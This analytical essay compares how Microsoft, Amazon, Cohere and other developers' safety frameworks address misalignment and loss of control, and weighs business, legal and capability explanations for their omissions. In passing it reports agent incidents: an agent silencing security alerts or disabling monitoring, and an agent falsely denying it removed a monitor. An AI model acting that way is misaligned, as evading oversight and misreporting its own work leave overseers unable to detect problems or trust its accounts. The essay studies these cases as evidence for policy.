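Misalignment in AI agents is now known, because two leading developers have published cases and described the causes as far as they understand them. It is also observable, since OpenAI found its cases in its own agents' work and Cohere watched one happen.

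Measurement has made less progress. METR grades the severity of each case in its database, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The database includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from OpenAI and two that companies shared anonymously. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR warns that public accounts often contain very little information, and that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

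To judge whether 19 cases are many or few, one also needs to know how many tasks the agents attempted. Suppose an agent oversteps once in every 50,000 tasks. An office that gives it 200 tasks a day would see this about once a year and might never connect the incidents. A bank that gives it 50,000 tasks a day would see about one a day. Cohere sells to banks, so even a very low rate could matter to its customers. Cohere could estimate the rate for its own agents with simulations like those Amazon ran on Nova Premier.

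The argument that the incidents were minor is a weak defense of Cohere, whose framework is about ordinary harms such as unfair summaries of CVs. OpenAI did not rate the October cases among its worst, and Anthropic called the impact of its own incidents minimal. This would be a strong defense for Microsoft or Amazon, which reserve their frameworks for extreme risks, because a false tip in a spam folder is very weak evidence that people will permanently lose control of AI.

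It may also be wrong to grade incidents by their direct damage. An agent that disables an alert may do no harm that day, but it makes the next problem harder to see. This matters especially to a company that acts only on observed risks. If agents sometimes switch off their monitoring, a record with no incidents could mean either that the agents are behaving well or that nobody can see when they misbehave.

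Cohere has never limited its evidence to its own products, and its rating for discrimination rested on published research. The incidents are therefore relevant to Cohere even if they happened elsewhere, mostly with models more capable than its own. Cohere does insist on judging risks in context, and a model that summarises leases without tools has few ways to overstep. But Cohere now also sells North Automations, which runs business workflows.

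The best reply is that these were ordinary security failures. An agent that can silence the security team's alerts has too much access, and a company can take some away. A rule like Amazon's, which requires a second person to approve every change to its code, might have caught the missing monitor. OpenAI itself now offers customers a check of this kind. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and can stop the agent if it seems to have misread its instructions. According to the documentation, the system can miss problems and flag innocent work, so OpenAI recommends human approval for consequential actions.

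This reply is right about much of the remedy, but it is weaker on the agent that denied removing the monitor, because narrower permissions don't make an agent's answers true. Security staff would deal with a dishonest employee by relying on records the employee can't alter. The same would work for an agent, but somebody first has to decide that the agent's own account of its work needs checking. That means testing how often the account is false, which amounts to testing for misalignment.

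Cohere's framework would still cover the incidents if they were called security failures, because it already covers attacks on its systems and lists "excessive agency" among its key risks. If Cohere prefers to treat them that way, it could define "excessive agency" in the framework and commit to testing each new model for it in the sandbox where it caught Qwen.

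## Do the firms' business positions explain the narrower scope?

In February 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere all sold AI mainly to businesses, and none made one of the best models. Either fact might explain why they wrote less about misalignment than Anthropic or Google DeepMind did. Other possible reasons are that Microsoft and Amazon resell other developers' models, that no law yet required more, or that the companies' leaders doubted the risk. Each explanation can be roughly tested by looking at other companies.

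| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Business customers think of safety as security and legal compliance | Companies that sell to businesses write about data theft, bias and insecure code, and leave out loss of control |
| The company's models trail the best ones | Companies far behind leave out the most advanced dangers and add them as they catch up |
| The company mostly sells other developers' models | Resellers write thin frameworks, because somebody else's framework covers the strongest models they sell |
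| The company writes what the law requires | Frameworks change when laws change, and in the ways the laws specify |
| The company's leaders doubt the risk | Frameworks follow the leaders' stated views, whatever the company sells |

The explanations overlap. For instance, a company that resells good models has less reason to build one, and a chief executive who finds talk of catastrophe absurd may prefer customers who agree. Twelve published frameworks are too few to separate the five causes cleanly, but some of the predictions fail clearly enough to be evidence against the explanations behind them.

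### An omission most companies shared

Like Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, most companies had no entry for loss of control or misalignment in their frameworks. METR listed the threats that each of the twelve frameworks covered in December 2025, and only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI had such an entry. Six companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, covered automated AI research. Cohere, Meta, G42 and NVIDIA covered neither misalignment nor automated AI research.

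If nine of twelve companies leave something out, three companies picked at random will all have left it out 38% of the time (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10). Counting Anthropic and OpenAI among the nine is a little strict, since they have no separate entry for misalignment but deal with it under AI research. If they don't count as omitting it, the figure falls to about 16% (7/12 × 6/11 × 5/10). Either way, the shared omission is only weak evidence that something the three companies have in common caused it.

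Naming loss of control in a framework may not commit a company to much, either. Naver named it, but METR found no capability thresholds in its framework, so Naver, much like Microsoft in 2026, set no level of ability at which it would act. Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve documents overall scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. It called measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, because companies typically described open research questions instead of measures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies' safety practices more broadly, gave no company better than a C- for existential safety, and most got a D or below. So the weakness to be explained is partly shared by the whole industry.

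### What the three companies sell

When Microsoft wrote its first framework, it depended on OpenAI, its partner since 2019, for its most capable models. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, their contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and if it did, Microsoft risked losing access to later models.

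The companies replaced these terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and that an independent panel would verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before such a declaration, its models would face compute limits, but these were far above the compute used to train the leading models of the day. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032. It held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and still described OpenAI as its "frontier model partner". In April 2026, a further amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, so OpenAI could sell all its products through other clouds (Microsoft, 2026).

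Microsoft was also reducing its dependence on OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’*, summarises a report by The Information on Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Office programs. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot handled Excel and PowerPoint badly. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, which he later said was "heresy" at the time. Copilot now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. In July 2026, Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported that Microsoft had begun moving some features to its own models.

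Amazon's main role in AI has been to run other companies' models in its data centres. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, calls this profitable but says Amazon seemed "stuck on the sidelines" in developing models. Amazon's Bedrock catalogue offers cloud customers models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, so Amazon makes money whichever one they pick. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and has committed $33 billion to it, according to Stan (2026) in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*.

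In the same article, from 17 June 2026, Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's models and chips, admitted that the company's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding workloads, but he hoped Amazon would be among the leaders within a year. Six weeks later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon had stopped treating most of the Nova line as a development priority, including Nova Premier, the model it had tested most publicly under its framework. Existing customers kept their support, and the money went to a single new effort, Frontier Model Research, whose first model was Ergo.

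Cohere, by contrast, sells mainly its own models. When it published its framework, it listed finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and the public sector among its customers' industries. Cohere (2026) now describes itself as a provider of "sovereign AI" for regulated industries and governments, meaning AI that a country or company runs under its own control, so that no foreign supplier can read its data or switch off the service. In September 2026 Cohere signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German developer with a similar pitch. Regulators still had to approve the merger (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company would have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto.

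In late October 2026, Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that aimed to raise C$7 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value*, names Canada, Nvidia and the German retailer Schwarz Group among the backers. Cohere's revenue appears to be below US$500 million a year. If so, its C$35.7 billion valuation is at least fifty times its revenue, assuming about C$1.40 to the US dollar. At that price, investors are paying mostly for future sales to banks and governments, so Cohere has a strong reason to write documents that these customers like.

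### Nine developers side by side

The table covers Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and six other developers. The third column shows scores on FrontierSWE v2, a public programming benchmark, taken from the launch post for Amazon's Ergo. Anthropic's 69.9 was the highest score in that post.

| Company | Main customers | Distance from the frontier, 2026 | Autonomy | Automated AI research | Loss of control |
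|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Businesses, through Office and its cloud | Behind; by its own account, a June model matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding | Four levels | Top level of autonomy | Named since February 2026, without levels |
| Amazon | Businesses, through its cloud | 31.5 | No | Full automation only | No |
| Cohere | Banks, governments and other regulated organisations | Behind; no comparable score | Mentioned only as other companies' concern | No | No |
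| Anthropic | Businesses and individuals | 69.9 | Under AI research | Yes, starting from a junior researcher's work | Under AI research, as an argument about misaligned goals |
| Meta | Users of its apps, and advertisers | 11.1 (an open model) | No separate entry | No separate entry | Absent from the first framework, one of three risk areas in the second |
| NVIDIA | Buyers of AI chips | 3.6 | One factor in rating a model's risk | No | No |
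| Magic | Software developers | Behind; no comparable score | Self-copying | Yes | Not by name |
| Naver | South Korean consumers and businesses | Behind; no comparable score | No separate entry | No | Named, without capability thresholds |
| G42 | Governments and businesses, mainly in the United Arab Emirates | Behind; no comparable score | No | No | No |

The scores need some care because they date from December 2026, while most of the frameworks are from 2024 or 2025, and a company's position may have changed in between. Amazon ran some of the tests itself, and the number doesn't reflect that Meta also builds closed models. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) notes that Microsoft's comparison still needed neutral replication. Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman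 told staff in October that a newer Microsoft model had overtaken OpenAI's, so the gap may have narrowed.

### The same customers, different frameworks

Anthropic is strong evidence against the theory that business customers explain the omission, because it also sells to businesses and its framework still addresses misalignment. A bank can choose either Anthropic's Claude or one of Amazon's own models from Amazon's catalogue, and its idea of safety is the same in both cases. Yet Anthropic's framework required an argument about misaligned goals once a model could do a junior researcher's work, while Amazon's never mentions such goals. Microsoft's Office customers now use Claude too.

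Selling to businesses also doesn't easily explain the narrow scope of Meta's first framework, which covered only weapons and cyberattacks. Meta sells advertising to businesses, but most people who use its AI do so through consumer apps.

Cohere's customers do seem to explain what it included. It wrote that enterprise risks are "distinct" from those of consumer chatbots, and its examples (biased CV summaries, insecure code) are what a bank's compliance department would ask about. "Sovereign AI" also lets a bank run Cohere's model on its own servers and decide who can see the data and when to turn off the machine. The bank still can't be sure that an agent told to delete a password has done so. A buyer could easily assume that controlling the servers also means controlling what the agent does.

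By late 2026, business customers were asking for more than data security. Herrera reports that Amazon used its annual conference to promote governance and security features for AI agents that its customers wanted. Microsoft now offers tools called ASSERT and Agent Control Specification, which let developers test agents against their own policies and place controls at critical points in an agent's work. Microsoft writes that organisations must be able to see what their systems are doing and "intervene when necessary".

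If customers shaped the frameworks, we would expect this demand to appear there too, but so far it has mostly appeared in products. Companies have a commercial reason for this, since they can sell a control that customers switch on and operate themselves, while a threshold in a framework brings in no revenue and can delay a release. This explanation fits the evidence better than the broader theory that business customers don't care about misalignment. Still, Anthropic shows that a company can adopt a threshold despite these drawbacks.

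### Trailing the leaders

It seems reasonable that a company with weaker models would write less about the most advanced dangers. Nova Premier failed to produce a working repair of a damaged model, so Amazon had little reason to plan in detail for a model that could run a laboratory. NVIDIA, G42 and Cohere also fit this pattern.

Trailing the leading developers does not by itself explain a narrower scope, because Magic and Naver are both well behind them and still included risks related to misalignment. Magic, a small start-up, wrote that it saw "at least four threat models of concern" as its systems became more capable, including automated AI research and self-copying, and it gave illustrative levels for each. It postponed the expensive work of developing detailed tests with experts, promising to do it before deploying frontier coding models. Naver named loss of control as a risk.

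Magic's approach shows why being behind other developers is a weak excuse for leaving a risk out of a framework. A company can write "if our model can do this, we will do that" years before it has to act, and the threshold requires almost no work until a model comes near it. Being behind is a good reason to postpone testing, and perhaps to keep the plan short.

The frontier also keeps moving, but the dangers depend on what a model can do. On Amazon's own held-out set of programming tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, compared with 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 40.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Amazon labels as the previous generation. On that test at least, Amazon now has a more capable model than Anthropic had not long ago. Anthropic already had detailed rules by then, while Amazon still has the framework it wrote in February 2025. If distance from the frontier explained the short list, Amazon should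 be adding to it about now.

Being behind may even make some promises easier to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached a dangerous level. Some of them made a pause depend on what competitors do. Microsoft kept its promise to pause when it revised its framework in 2026. It may have taken the promise more seriously, or it may have kept it because pausing its own models would hurt its business much less. Copilot could go on using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whereas a leading laboratory that paused would have no rival's model to sell.

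### When the strongest model belongs to somebody else

Microsoft writes that its framework "governs first party frontier model development", though since 2026 Microsoft has also screened models from other developers that it substantially fine-tunes. Amazon's framework covers the frontier models Amazon develops. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which publishes companies' answers to the G7 questionnaire, Amazon likewise describes how it tests Nova, though most of the models in its catalogue come from other developers.

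In early 2025 this arrangement made some sense. Any worry at Microsoft about AI escaping human control would have been mainly about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's own framework had a critical level for self-copying. A model's developer knows the most about it and can change its training, so it is usually the right company to test it.

But it leaves a gap once models act as agents. Suppose the office manager's agent runs on Claude inside Copilot. Anthropic trained and tested the model under its own framework, and Microsoft connected it to her customer database and decided which permissions it could have. If the agent deletes four hundred records, the cause lies partly in the model and partly in the connection. Microsoft's framework didn't require Microsoft to assess Claude, and Anthropic couldn't test her office's setup. Microsoft's general rules for responsible AI cover every system it deploys,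 and its approval controls would help her, but neither company's frontier framework covers the combination of model and connection.

So reselling helps to explain why the two frameworks cover few models, but not why they cover few risks. A company can limit its framework to its own models and still name loss of control as a risk for them, as Microsoft has done since February 2026. Nor does reselling explain why Cohere's framework has the lowest score of the twelve, since Cohere sells mainly its own models.

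### Law or ambition in Microsoft's revision

Microsoft added loss of control to its revised framework in February 2026, and the timing seems to fit two explanations. Microsoft might have added the risk because regulators had named it. The European Code came out in July 2025, California adopted its law in September, and New York's governor signed the first version of that state's law in December. Alternatively, Microsoft might have added the risk because it now planned to build the kind of model that might cause it. The company won the right to pursue AGI by itself on 28 October, and Suleyman published his essay on superintelligence in November.

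The other edits suggest that a plan to build AGI did not prompt Microsoft to revise its framework. Such a plan would have given it reason to write more about automated AI research, which might well be how it gets to AGI, and about models it uses only in-house. But it left the autonomy levels unchanged and may have let some in-house models out of scope. It also added harmful manipulation, which has little to do with AGI, and promised to review the framework half as often, which it is unlikely to have done if it had become more worried.

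Microsoft's change log supports the same conclusion. It attributes the changes to the new rules and, in one case, to "emerging industry standards", and does not mention the new agreement with OpenAI. The six-monthly reviews promised in 2025 had apparently not added any risks before these changes, since METR's December comparison still lists the original three.

The law explains the wording well, but not fully, because Amazon and Cohere signed the same European Code without visibly changing their frameworks. Perhaps Microsoft's business plans determined whether the rules mattered to it, and the rules then determined what it wrote. By 2026 Microsoft was building large models of its own, which could bring it under the Code's safety chapter. But Amazon also spent 2026 building a large model, so this explanation fits it less well.

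Like Microsoft's framework, Meta's second one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, seems strongly influenced by law. It came out after METR's December 2025 comparison, and by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had noted its provisions on loss of control. Its three risk areas are chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, which are close to the three in California's definition of catastrophic risk. They don't include manipulation, which the European Code requires frameworks to cover. Meta also plans to send "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks of using its models internally, as California's law requires.

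But Meta went well beyond a bare entry. It promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, including that it accepts being shut down and doesn't seek power by coercion, and to report how well the model meets it. Its reports on new models will also cover results on controllability and any tendency to scheme that training has encouraged. So a large company facing the same laws wrote a good deal about loss of control at about the time Microsoft wrote one paragraph.

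The rest of Meta's revision is mixed. Meta previously wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" in a table. The new sentence keeps the measures but drops the words about stopping. Another edit made the framework stricter by changing the test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Under the old wording, a developer could argue that its model added nothing unique because an equally capable rival model existed, which is roughly the best defence Amazon has for releasing Ergo. The new wording makes that argument much harder.

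### Which explanations survive for each firm

The law best explains Microsoft's 2026 revision, and Microsoft gives the same explanation. The 2025 version is harder to explain. Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is consistent with the omission of loss of control, but a company content to leave the frontier to its partner had little need to write a level for fully automated AI research, as Microsoft did. Doubt among its leaders doesn't fit at all, at least since Suleyman began writing about how to contain and align very capable systems.

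Microsoft's own reasons deserve some weight. It wanted rules that matched a model's abilities and didn't burden its many small models, and it had no accepted method for testing loss of control. Judging by Stelling and colleagues' scores, hardly anyone else had one either. Microsoft has also written that it intends to move its first screening test towards measuring the tracked risks directly, including loss of control, as evaluations mature. It now lists "incident monitoring" among its ways of spotting new risks, so the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in autumn 2026 should inform its next yearly discussion, due by February 2027.

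Amazon's position behind the frontier and its business reselling other developers' models could each explain the narrower scope of its 2025 document, and the public evidence can't distinguish between them. The two may be one explanation, because a company that could sell Claude had less need to hurry with its own models. The argument that Amazon trails the frontier has become less convincing since Ergo. There is little evidence that Amazon doubts the danger of misalignment, since its executives have talked about testing and emergency brakes without dismissing that danger. At least some of its staff had the risk in mind, because they raised the danger of misaligned research cycles in the Nova Premier report.

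Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* leaves risks other than severe misuse to the company's broader work on responsible AI. This division makes sense for problems like biased answers, but it makes less sense for a model that evades its supervisors, a risk severe enough to belong in the framework alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

Cohere is the only one of the three companies whose narrower scope could clearly still be explained by doubt about the risk. Gomez called debates about extinction absurd in 2023, well before the framework, so Cohere didn't invent the view to justify the document. Its customers could also explain the scope, though Anthropic sells to businesses too. The two explanations are very hard to separate, since a company that sells reliable office software to banks has good reason to employ a chief executive who thinks the alarming scenarios are far-fetched, and Gomez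 co-founded the company. Separating them would take a case where they conflict. If banks began to demand tests for deceptive agents and Cohere refused, that would suggest belief explains the scope, whereas if Gomez changed his mind and the framework stayed the same, that would suggest sales do.

Cohere also deserves credit for arguing for its narrower scope, which Microsoft and Amazon hardly did. Its argument has serious faults, but it may well be the real reason Cohere left out loss of control.

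None of this establishes anyone's motive. The same omission could come from a considered judgement, a lawyer's caution, a deadline (all three documents appeared within days of the Paris summit) or nobody having raised the subject. Several people write a document like this, and each may have a different reason for accepting a sentence. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do in practice, and that their scoring, which involves subjective judgement, records whether a commitment is present more than how good it is.

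Evidence about the firms' motives would have to come from internal drafts, minutes or people who took part in the decisions. For example, if METR suggested adding loss of control in its feedback on Amazon's draft and Amazon declined, Amazon's reply would be better evidence of its reasons than any comparison of published frameworks.
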